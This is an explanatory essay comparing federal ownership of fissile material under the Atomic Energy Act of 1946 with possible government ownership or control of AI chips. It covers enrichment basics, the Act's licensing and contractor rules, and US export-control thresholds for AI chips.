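# Government Ownership of Fissile Material under the Atomic Energy Act, and Whether AI Chips Could Be Held the Same Way

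## Fissile material, AI chips and the question of state ownership

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the U.S. nuclear program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also made the federal government the sole owner of fissile material, meaning the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly every plant able to produce it. Private companies could handle the material with the AEC's permission, but they could not own it until Congress changed the law in 1964. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now compare advanced computer chips to fissile material. If the comparison holds, a government might be able to own the chips in the same way.

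### Fissile material and the two routes to a bomb

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both run on fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus by a neutron. Each split releases energy and further neutrons, which can split more nuclei in turn. A reactor holds this chain reaction at a steady rate; a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) gives the usual definition of fissile material: nuclei that slow neutrons can split. The two most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number identifies the isotope, a variant of an element with its own count of neutrons. (The 1946 Act used the term "fissionable material", and the law that replaced it in 1954 used "special nuclear material".)

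Natural uranium cannot be used to make a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which fast neutrons can split but which cannot sustain a chain reaction, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling 1999). One route to a weapon is therefore enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. This is hard because the two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to use their difference in weight, which is only three neutrons in a nucleus of more than 230 particles. By Gosling's account, a single laboratory spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. Gaseous diffusion became the dominant method. Pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, the lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and the plant repeats the step in a long cascade.

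The degree of enrichment determines how uranium can be used. A typical power reactor uses uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has 90 percent or more. About 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium would be enough for a first-generation bomb, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Uranium is so dense that this amount would fill little more than a liter.

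The other route is to make plutonium in a reactor. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces, but uranium-238 turns into plutonium-239 after it absorbs a neutron, so a reactor fueled with natural uranium produces plutonium as it runs. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium. This is easier than separating isotopes, though the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The United States took both routes during the Second World War, using uranium in the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

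On either route, the difficult step took place at a few enormous industrial sites, so whoever held those sites held almost all the fissile material in the country.

### Who held the material in 1945 and 1946

The holder was the Army. Its Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, had built the bomb with a workforce of about 130,000 at its peak and a physical plant that Gosling compares in size to the American automobile industry. Private companies ran most of the plant for the government. When the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) reported to Congress on what it had inherited, its list of government-owned installations included a 59,000-acre reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Tennessee Eastman operated one uranium separation plant and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals another. At Hanford, in Washington State, General Electric operated the plutonium reactors on a site of nearly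 400,000 acres. By then the Manhattan District had just over 5,000 direct employees, while its contractors had more than 50,000. This arrangement, in which the state owns a plant and a private firm runs it under contract, is called "government-owned, contractor-operated". It allowed the government to change operators and keep ownership, as it did at Hanford in 1946, when DuPont, which had run the site during the war, insisted on leaving and Groves brought in General Electric.

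Congress acted because nobody had settled who would run the wartime nuclear complex in peacetime. Groves had expected to hand it to a civilian commission soon after the war and at first only tried to keep it intact. The Department of Energy's *Postscript* to its history of the project describes the effects of the delay: operating contracts were due to expire, scientists left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and the Army had to shut down one of Hanford's three reactors and run the other two at lower power to make them last. The first bill, known as the May-Johnson bill, would have given the military a strong presence on the new commission and set penalties of up to ten years in prison for security violations. Many of the project's scientists objected, President Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute in December 1945 that put civilians in charge.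 Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, and the AEC took over on January 1, 1947.

That fight was over whether soldiers or civilians would control atomic energy, and hardly concerned private enterprise. Groves and the wartime science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the House that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power, and the McMahon bill kept the government's monopoly while changing who would exercise it. The US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) gives "the common defense and security" as the reason for government ownership, and its opening section states that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society. Congress was therefore writing into law an existing monopoly over a material with almost no commercial users, and it had no nuclear industry to expropriate. People who cite the Act as a precedent can easily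 forget this, but it matters a good deal for computing, where a private industry already exists.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

A modern AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but popular models answer a great many questions. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already accounted for most AI computation.

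An AI chip is a processor that performs, in parallel on a massive scale, the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A training cluster is a large number of these chips, networked so closely that they can work on one model together. The data center is the building that houses them, with its power supply and cooling. In the field, "compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The amounts used have grown quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times the computation it had used for GPT-2. Nothing about a chip marks it as a training chip, and the same hardware can generally train a model one month and serve customers the next.

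Different companies usually design, make, own and use AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips that supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon design their own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips, using memory from three suppliers and lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

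According to Epoch AI's public dataset *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, but rent them from cloud companies, often under long partnerships. Epoch AI also believes that these developers probably use less than half of all AI compute, though their share is growing. If a government took possession of every AI chip, most of that hardware would therefore have little to do with the most advanced models.

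What a government could reach also depends on where the chips are made and used, and who pays for them. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), but the factories that make the chips are mainly in Taiwan. Private money pays for most of this infrastructure. *The Compute Coalition* puts the biggest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion in 2026, or about 2 percent of US economic output. In 1946, by contrast, the federal government owned the factories that made fissile material and had paid for them.

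### The analogy

The case for treating compute like fissile material starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, whereas algorithms and trained models are information that anyone with access can easily copy. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI: large concentrations of it are detectable, its holder can exclude others from using it, its quantity is measurable, and its supply chain has very few suppliers. In this last respect, chips may even be easier to control than fissile material. Belfield points out that each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

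In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and that people can directly control physical access to compute, unlike algorithms and data.

Sastry and colleagues compare uranium processing with AI development stage by stage. Miners and mills turn ore into a uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn the concentrate into reactor fuel or, with more work, bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model of lesser or greater capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and outsiders have some chance of observing them.

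In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues correct their own analogy, and the correction matters more for ownership than the original analogy does. Because a chip processes data, its proper counterpart is a centrifuge (a spinning machine that enriches uranium). A data center then corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. The 1946 Act had separate rules for material and production plants, and on this reading chips belong with the plants. The analogy is weakest for the trained model, because a government with title to a kilogram of plutonium knows that nobody else has that kilogram, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Sastry and colleagues concede this weakness, noting that access to bomb designs has often not been enough to produce a bomb, while published weights let a moderately skilled person avoid the whole cost of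 training.

Chips also differ from plutonium and uranium at the border, because they don't give off radiation that inspectors can measure. This is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists smuggling among the places where the nuclear comparison fails.

The most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, points out that customers buy the company's processors for video games, logistics and medical imaging, and says he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. This is a fair objection to calling chips weapons. It is weaker against the comparison with fissile material, which also has peaceful uses, though a much narrower range of them. The objection is strongest against government ownership, because an export rule can leave hospitals and game studios alone,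 while a general transfer of title would affect them all unless the law defined its target very carefully.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and defends the practice against such objections. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where it breaks down, because we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, and it is a reason to examine the 1946 Act. The Act is also a less familiar precedent than one might expect. Hatz sorts the literature into early development, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation, with no separate category for government ownership. Hendrycks and colleagues invoke enriched uranium but propose licenses, inspections and chips that report their location, all of which leave the chips in private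 hands.

### Four things called nationalization

When people do discuss ownership, they usually call it "nationalization", a word that covers at least four different arrangements. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in The Cairo Review, argues that the term can obscure as much as it clarifies, and treats outright seizure as the most extreme of a range of controls. To compare these arrangements with the nuclear case, it helps to ask exactly what the state would own.

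A government might own the input to a technology. The United States did this with plutonium and enriched uranium, which remained federal property even when a university or company held them. The equivalent for compute would be federal ownership of AI chips, which private users would borrow or lease.

The government might own the plant, as it did at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The equivalent for AI chips is a federal training cluster that a cloud company operates under contract, and chips elsewhere could stay private.

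State ownership could also mean owning the firm. The 1946 Act did not nationalize companies, and General Electric and Monsanto worked inside the nuclear monopoly for years as ordinary private corporations. In AI, however, ownership of firms gets the most press attention. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI laboratories.

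Finally, the state could control use without owning anything. The US government did this in wartime when it rationed steel, copper and aluminum, and has done it since 2022 through export controls on AI chips.

In practice, the government could have one of these arrangements without the others. Buying a leading AI developer might give it very few chips, since the developer probably rents them. Conversely, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could absorb so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would be close to nationalizing the developers without acquiring any of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether a US national project would take the form of nationalized developers, a separate state project or a public-private partnership.

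Governments already have some control over AI chips without owning them, though opinions differ on how well this works. It is much less clear whether government ownership of the chips, the clusters or the companies would suit compute.

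## What the 1946 Act took and what it left in private hands

Four sections of the Atomic Energy Act contain its main property rules. Section 4 covers plants, section 5 materials, section 7 commercial use, and section 9 the property that the government already had. The US Congress took all fissile material, took the plants but exempted small research facilities, and left most uranium ore in private hands under a licensing system.

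### Title to the material

Section 5 made every "right, title, and interest" in fissile material the property of the AEC. The rule covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other chain-reacting material that the AEC might add, whether "now or hereafter produced". Title passed by force of law, without the owner's signature, so a gram of plutonium made in 1950 belonged to the AEC as soon as it existed. The rule applied to any amount of fissile material, although Congress let people trade "unimportant" quantities of uranium ore without a license.

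Congress promised just compensation to people who owned fissile material when the Act became law, owned a substance that the Commission later classed as fissile, or lawfully made fissile material in privately financed research. The Commission set the amount. An owner who found it too low received half and could sue for the rest. Since the Army held almost all the material in the country, few people can have had a claim when Truman signed the Act. The promise about later classifications would matter more for chips, because under it the Commission could turn private property into federal property by widening a definition, as long as the government paid.

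The Commission could let a former owner keep physical custody of fissile material after losing title, or legal ownership. From sixty days after the Act took effect, it was a crime to import or export fissile material, or to possess or transfer it without permission. A willful offender faced up to five years in prison. If he had meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

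These prohibitions applied to the rest of the government too. The Act's definition of a "person" included every federal agency except the Commission, so the Army, like DuPont, could not own plutonium. The Army received material or weapons only when the president directed the Commission to deliver them. Even when the military had custody of most of the arsenal, it could not use the weapons without presidential authority (Wellerstein 2018, *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). If Congress copied this arrangement for chips, the Defense Department, like every other user, would have to borrow its chips from a civilian agency.

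Section 9 required the president to transfer to the Commission all federal interests in fissile material, atomic weapons, production plants, patents, contracts and technical information. This was surely the largest transfer in the Act by value, but it took nothing from private owners because it covered only what the government already owned.

The same section exempted the Commission's property from state and local taxes. The Commission could make payments to local governments in place of those taxes, but generally no more than the property would have owed in the condition in which the government acquired it. A county with a plutonium reactor on former farmland could therefore expect roughly the tax on a farm, unless the project had put special burdens on the county. Under a similar rule, a county with a new federal data center would receive roughly the tax on the land before the center was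 built.

### Borrowing from the Commission

The Commission could lend fissile material, with or without charge, for research, medical therapy, or commercial uses it had licensed. Congress directed the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research" as far as practicable, after providing for its own needs and for conservation.

The Act also barred any applicant from obtaining enough material to build a bomb. Two borrowers could not lawfully pool their loans to get around this limit, because any transfer between them needed the Commission's permission. The Commission could not lend material to foreign governments, for use outside US jurisdiction, or to anyone whose borrowing it considered a danger to national security.

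Some of these rules left the Commission no choice. It had to refuse applicants who were not equipped to meet its safety standards, and recall material from borrowers who ignored those standards, broke the law, or used the material in a way they had not disclosed in their applications. A laboratory that borrowed enriched uranium for one experiment could lose it by using it for another, even a safe one.

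Commercial use was much harder to start. Under section 7, the Commission first had to report to the president that a use had become practical, with an estimate of its "social, political, economic, and international effects". The report then went to Congress, and the Commission could not issue a license until Congress had been in session for another ninety days. Licenses were nonexclusive, ran for a fixed period and could be revoked at any time. Licensees had to share technical data with the Commission so that others could enter the field, and the Commission had to refuse or restrict any license that might foster a monopoly.

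One sentence in section 7 mattered more than all of these conditions. It barred the Commission from licensing any activity, other than research, that incidentally produced fissile material. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run, so no private company could operate one, regardless of its safety or Congress's view of the ninety-day report. The Commission could, however, sell utilities the surplus energy from its own production plants. In trying to keep bomb material in federal hands, Congress also closed the civilian nuclear power industry to private firms before that industry existed. It relaxed the rule only when it rewrote the law in 1954.

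Unlike atomic energy in 1946, AI is already in wide commercial use. A law that made every commercial use of AI wait for a report and ninety days of congressional session would have to begin by shutting down existing products.

### The small-facility exception

Section 4 made it a crime to own a plant for producing fissile material, or to produce any, except as the section allowed. The Commission was to be the "exclusive owner" of all such plants except those that were useful for research and too slow, in the Commission's opinion, to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time". A small plant that made enriched uranium for sale would not qualify for the exception because it was not useful for research, and a large research reactor might not qualify because it could make material too quickly.

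Congress left the Commission to set both the quantity and the time. Congress also defined a production facility to include any important component especially designed for one. A manufacturer needed a license to make or sell such a component, such as the porous barriers in a diffusion plant, even if it did not intend to enrich uranium itself.

The exception depends on a rate of production, while the limit on loans depends on a quantity. The rate is the better model for compute, because someone with half the usual number of chips can often finish the same training run in about twice the time, whereas someone with half a bomb's worth of plutonium cannot get a bomb by waiting. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and training a frontier model takes 10^26 operations. If the work divides evenly, a university with 1,000 chips would need about eight years, and a company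 with 100,000 chips about a month. A Commission for compute could reasonably leave the university's cluster alone and take ownership of the company's.

If chips are the counterpart of centrifuges, as Sastry and colleagues suggest, the part of the Act to copy is section 4 rather than section 5, which claimed even the smallest amount of fissile material. Section 4's exception would still need changes, because its first condition protects only research. Most AI chips do commercial work, and the 1946 wording would not protect even a small commercial cluster.

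Congress made private ownership of plants unlawful and authorized the Commission to buy, requisition or condemn them and the land under them, with just compensation. Unlike with material, it did not declare that title had already passed. The difference hardly mattered in 1946, since the federal government already owned the large plants.

### How contractors ran the state's plants

Congress told the Commission to produce fissile material in its own plants and allowed it to hire others to run them. This put the wartime system of government-owned, contractor-operated plants into law. The contractor had to produce the material, and the contract had to ban subcontracting without the Commission's approval and require reports, compliance with safety and security rules, and "frequent inspection" by the Commission's employees. The contractor's staff could see secret data only after the Federal Bureau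 of Investigation had investigated them and the Commission had approved them.

The Commission could pay in advance, and it could skip competitive bidding if it certified that national security required doing so. The president decided at least once a year how much fissile material these plants should produce.

A looser version of the arrangement applied to science. In *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan describe a plan for the national laboratories in which the government would provide and own the buildings and equipment, while universities in the region supplied the scientists and the leadership. They add that this was the theory, and that in 1947 rumors of a centralized laboratory with government scientists cast doubt on the Commission's enthusiasm. A federal research cluster could follow the same plan without a new concept of property. The government would own the chips and the building,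 and academics would run the experiments.

A commercial cloud company would be a less suitable contractor for a federal cluster than General Electric was for Hanford, because it would probably also run its own clusters and compete with the government for chips, electricity and engineers. General Electric had no private plutonium business to protect. The 1946 Act removed this conflict of interest by banning private plants, but a federal program that left private clusters in place would have to manage it by contract.

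### Lighter rules for uranium ore

Congress mostly chose not to claim uranium still in the ground. The Act put uranium, thorium and their ores in a separate class, source material, which private people could own. The Commission could add other substances to this class only with the president's approval.

Once ore was out of the ground, anyone who transferred, received or exported it needed a license, except for small quantities. The Commission could demand reports on who owned, held, refined or shipped source material, but not for ore still in the ground or where the paperwork would discourage independent prospecting. Congress evidently wanted people to look for uranium and feared that heavy regulation would deter them.

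Besides requiring licenses, Congress directed the Commission to buy, requisition or condemn as much source material as it needed, with just compensation, and allowed it to guarantee prices. Officials could inspect private land for deposits without the owner's consent, but they needed consent for exploratory operations.

The government kept more on public land. Senator Carl Hatch's committee reported a separate bill on public land deposits in March 1946, and *Fissionable materials* (Hatch, 1946) described its purpose as reserving all deposits of such materials for the use of the United States. The final Act did this for uranium and thorium on public land, subject to valid existing claims. A miner could still dig, but the Commission could require delivery of the separated uranium. It then paid for discovery and extraction, including a profit, but not for the value of the uranium in the ground.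 Congress also denied any benefit to people who had worked on the bomb project and then used its secret information about deposits to stake a claim.

A comparable regime for chips would leave title with Amazon or Google, require a license for every sale, and let the government requisition chips if it needed to. Most current proposals for controlling chips resemble this. In 1946, Congress considered such a regime sufficient for a material that was indispensable to the bomb but needed much more processing before it could be used in one.

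### Why Congress chose ownership

The wording of the ownership clause changed as the bill moved through Congress. *The McMahon Act*, from National Academies Press, reprints a version in which anyone who owned fissile material "shall forthwith transfer" it to the Commission. It presents this version as the text of the Act, but the version differs from the law Truman signed and is evidently an earlier draft. Both houses passed the final text on July 26, 1946, according to the American Institute of Physics.

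Under the draft, the government would have depended on each owner to hand over title. An owner who refused would have been breaking the law but might have kept title until he complied. The final Act vested title in the government automatically, so owners had nothing to refuse. The difference would be much larger for AI chips, because millions of them have owners, lenders and tenants with claims on them. A duty to transfer would require a very large number of separate transactions. Automatic vesting would settle all the titles in one day, though officials would still have to find the chips.

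Congress also tightened the lending rules. The draft directed the Commission to distribute material to all research applicants and to recall it only from those who could not or did not meet safety standards. The final Act also limited distribution to less than the amount needed for a bomb and provided for recalling material used in undisclosed ways, neither of which was in the draft's distribution clause.

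President Truman gave his reasons for federal ownership in a letter to McMahon dated February 1, 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He said he had drawn on information from the hearings of McMahon's committee. He argued that the government must be the "exclusive owner and producer" of fissile material because the drawbacks of a monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own or make something that affected the whole country's safety. He added that the benefits of atomic energy were "the heritage of the people". He also wanted a commission that could carry out any international agreement on inspection or production at once, which is easier when a single agency holds everything.

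This is a good argument against uncontrolled private ownership, but Truman did not explain why licensed private ownership would be too dangerous. Groves, Bush and Conant did not explain this either when they argued to the House for government control, since a license is also a form of government control. Truman did not object to licensing itself. In the next paragraph of his letter, he proposed compulsory licensing of private patents so that companies could develop devices that used atomic energy. He may have thought that a device was harmless without its fuel, so a government that owned all the fuel could control the devices less strictly.

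Supporters of a government monopoly also argued, during the dispute over patents, that the public had already paid for the field's development. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a critical blog post, recounts how Senator Eugene Millikin spoke for ninety minutes in the House-Senate conference in favor of the Senate's strict patent rules. Byron Miller, who helped write the law, later described the speech approvingly and referred to "a field developed entirely at taxpayers' expense". This argument does not apply to the large AI clusters, because private companies paid for them. Anyone who wants the government to own those clusters will have to rely on Truman's argument from danger.

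### Three cases

Suppose a university runs a small reactor and makes a trace of plutonium. The university may own the reactor if the Commission agrees that the reactor could not produce enough plutonium for a weapon in a reasonable time, and the university needs no license for research. The plutonium, however, belongs to the Commission from the start. To keep it, the university must get permission, file regular reports, and accept frequent inspections. The Commission owes the university compensation if it paid for the work with private money, but the Act does not guarantee any if the work was federally funded.

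Under the 1946 Act, a miner owned the uranium ore on his own land. He needed no license from the Commission to mine or store it, but he and his buyer each needed one for a sale. The ore contained uranium-235 only at its natural concentration, so it did not count as fissile material. If a plant later enriched the uranium, the product was federal property. The miner would have sold the uranium by then, because he could not lawfully build an enrichment plant himself. If he refused to sell ore that the government wanted, the government could requisition it and pay him.

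The third case is a company that runs a diffusion plant, as Carbide & Carbon did at Oak Ridge. The company owned neither the plant nor the enriched uranium it produced. It supplied management and skilled labor, under inspection, and the president decided how much the plants would make. It could not use what it had learned to build a rival plant in the United States, and the Act also prohibited it from engaging "directly or indirectly" in production abroad. A similar clause for compute would stop American cloud companies from building large clusters in other countries. This would severely restrict firms with customers all over the world, but without the clause they could escape federal ownership by building elsewhere.

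### The rights of an owner, applied to chips

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, which different people can hold separately. The Act gave the Commission, or the president acting through it, the rights to exclude others, lend the material, recall it, inspect its use, set its price and decide how much to make. The government could hold some of these rights over chips without owning the chips.

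Excluding others from plutonium was simple because nobody could use it without having it. Developers can use chips they don't have by renting them over a network, so a ban on unauthorized possession would cover the cloud companies that hold the chips but not the developers. The right to exclude others from a single chip would mean deciding who may keep it, but for a cluster it would have to mean deciding who may run a program on it, which is closer to the licensing of use in section 7.

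Chips are in one way better suited to lending than nuclear fuel, because use does not consume them and they can be lent again. A federal lender could place chips in private data centers, as the Commission placed material in laboratories, or keep them in its own cluster and lend only computing time. Lending time would make it much easier to enforce a limit on each borrower, since the operator of a cluster can meter what every customer uses, while a borrower holding the chips could run them for months.

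Recall would be quick in a federal cluster, where the operator can cut off an account, and slow for chips in someone else's building. In both cases it would achieve less than it did for plutonium, because a borrower who returns the chips keeps any model trained on them. The right to recall is therefore useful mainly before or during a training run, so the owner would have to discover the violation early. Recall also does not require federal ownership. The Act imposed a similar recall duty for byproduct material (the radioactive substances that reactors create alongside plutonium) without declaring all of it federal property.

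The right to inspect depends even less on ownership. Congress gave the Commission access to licensed activities and private research, and let it demand reports on privately owned ore. A government could inspect private data centers under a similar law. Ownership would help because the state could write inspection into the terms of every lease and put its own staff in the building. Inspectors could count the chips fairly easily, but finding out what the chips were computing would be harder.

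Congress gave the Commission almost complete freedom over price, since the Act let it lend fissile material "with or without charge" and contained no pricing formula. A federal cluster could give universities free computing time and charge companies the full cost, while private clusters would still provide a market price for comparison. If the government owned every chip, there would be no market price to compare against. Officials would set the price of computing for search engines, hospitals and banks, and each industry would have reason to lobby for a discount.

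The last right, to decide quantity, belonged to the president. Each year he decided how much fissile material to produce, and he could base the decision on military plans because the main customer was the government's own weapons program. For chips, a president would have to replace the forecasts on which private companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Because most of the chip factories are in Taiwan, he could control how many chips the United States bought but not total world production. A licensing system could also cap purchases, but it could not make a company build a cluster it did not want. A government that owned the clusters could order more of them as well as fewer, if Congress provided the money.

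## Defining what is controlled: isotopes and chip performance

A government must define a class of things before it can own, license or lend them. Congress defined fissile material in a few lines, because the ability to sustain a chain reaction is a physical property of atoms. US export officials have been working on a comparable definition of an advanced AI chip since 2022. Their formula is precise and fairly easy to apply, but its limits are policy choices, which they have changed several times.

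### Isotopes in the 1946 and 1954 Acts

The US Congress defined fissile material in 1946 as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the Commission found "capable of releasing substantial quantities of energy through nuclear chain reaction". The definition excluded source material. It also covered "any material artificially enriched by any of the foregoing", so nobody could turn federal plutonium into private property by mixing it into ordinary uranium. Congress set no minimum degree of enrichment, so uranium with 1 percent uranium-235, up from the natural 0.7 percent, belonged to the government even though nobody could make a bomb from it.

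The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) added uranium-233, which forms when thorium absorbs a neutron and decays, to the list. It also changed the procedure for adding materials. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could decide alone. From 1954, it had to find that the material could release substantial atomic energy and that listing it would serve the common defense and security. The president then had to agree in writing, and the decision had to go to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for thirty days while Congress was in session, unless the committee waived the wait. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the AEC's licensing work, has never added a material to the list.

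The list has lasted because it depends on physical constants. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.4 neutrons on average when it splits, and a plutonium-239 nucleus about 2.9. These numbers largely determine the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, which is roughly 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium and 10 for plutonium. Bomb designers learned to use less through implosion, which compresses the core. Doubling a sphere's density cuts its critical mass to a quarter. The Hiroshima bomb, which did not use implosion, contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 25 for a first-generation weapon. Better design therefore reduced the material needed by a factor of two or three, but no design will make natural uranium explode.

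Within the class, quantity and enrichment determine how strict the rules are. The 1954 Act directed the Commission to base its licensing criteria on the material's physical characteristics, its amount and its intended use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses a formula that adds the grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more to 2.5 times the grams of plutonium and uranium-233. A total of 5,000 or more puts the holder in the strictest of three security categories. Someone with 4 kilograms of such uranium-235 and 500 grams of plutonium has a total of 5,250 and falls in the strictest category, although neither material would be enough alone. Ordinary power-reactor fuel stays in the lowest category regardless of quantity.

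The 20 percent enrichment line has a basis in physics, because the bare critical mass of uranium rises from about 50 kilograms at weapon grade to nearly 800 at 20 percent. But officials chose the exact figure, and they could have chosen 18 or 25 percent.

### How export rules define an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes most US export rules, defines controlled AI chips in an entry called 3A090. It printed the entry in full in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The central measure is "total processing performance", or TPP:

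TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The basic step in AI computation is to multiply two numbers and add a third, which the industry counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to put results at different lengths on one scale. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

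The speed in this formula is a theoretical peak, which the Bureau assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature. Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers often advertise a doubled speed on that basis, but the Bureau disregards the doubling.

A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters. Only silicon with three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The Bureau combines the two measures as follows.

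| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Most powerful chips (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful chips (3A090.b) | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful chips (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

These limits apply to any kind of processor that meets them, including graphics processors and Google's tensor processors. They do not apply to a chip with a TPP under 4,800 that was not designed or marketed for data centers, so the definition depends partly on the maker's intentions.

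A chip can process data only as fast as its memory delivers it, and memory is often the bottleneck when a model is generating answers. The Bureau therefore also controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor, if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to *BIS Reverses Course* by Introl, a data-center services company. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 limit. AMD's MI325X performs 1,300 trillion such operations, for a TPP of 20,800. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 limit. The H20's silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is 2.9, also below the 3.2 limit in the last row of the table.

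### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Nvidia had already done this once. The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), used a similar threshold of 4,800 but covered only chips that also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a score of 4,992, met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license under the rule.

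A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the communication test and added performance density. The bureau had learned that some uncontrolled chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. Its memory bandwidth was about 4 terabytes per second, more than that of Nvidia's much faster H100, so it was very good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's bandwidth.

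Nuclear engineers also work to a limit, enriching some research-reactor fuel to 19.75 percent, just below the 20 percent line. But 19.75 percent uranium is far less useful for a bomb, whereas the H20 remained a strong AI chip. A single performance number can't capture every way a chip is useful, so a designer can lower that number while keeping much of what customers want.

Since January 2026, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau has considered applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case if the chips' TPP is below 21,000 and their total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Above either limit, it presumes that it will refuse. The H200 and the MI325X both qualify, though the MI325X is only 200 points under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The policy covers only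 chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, so nobody can design a new chip to qualify. Because advertised specifications alone would be weak evidence, a US laboratory with no financial ties to the parties must also test a sample from each shipment, which is perhaps the closest the chip rules come to measuring the enrichment of a uranium sample.

### Many weak chips joined together

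Two half-kilogram pieces of plutonium contain as much material as a single one-kilogram piece, but linked chips deliver less than their combined individual computing power because they spend time waiting for one another. Even so, a large number of slower chips can outperform a smaller number of faster ones. In 2025 Huawei linked 384 of its own chips, each about a third as fast as Nvidia's best, into a system that could outperform Nvidia's 72-chip rack, though it needed about four times as much electricity.

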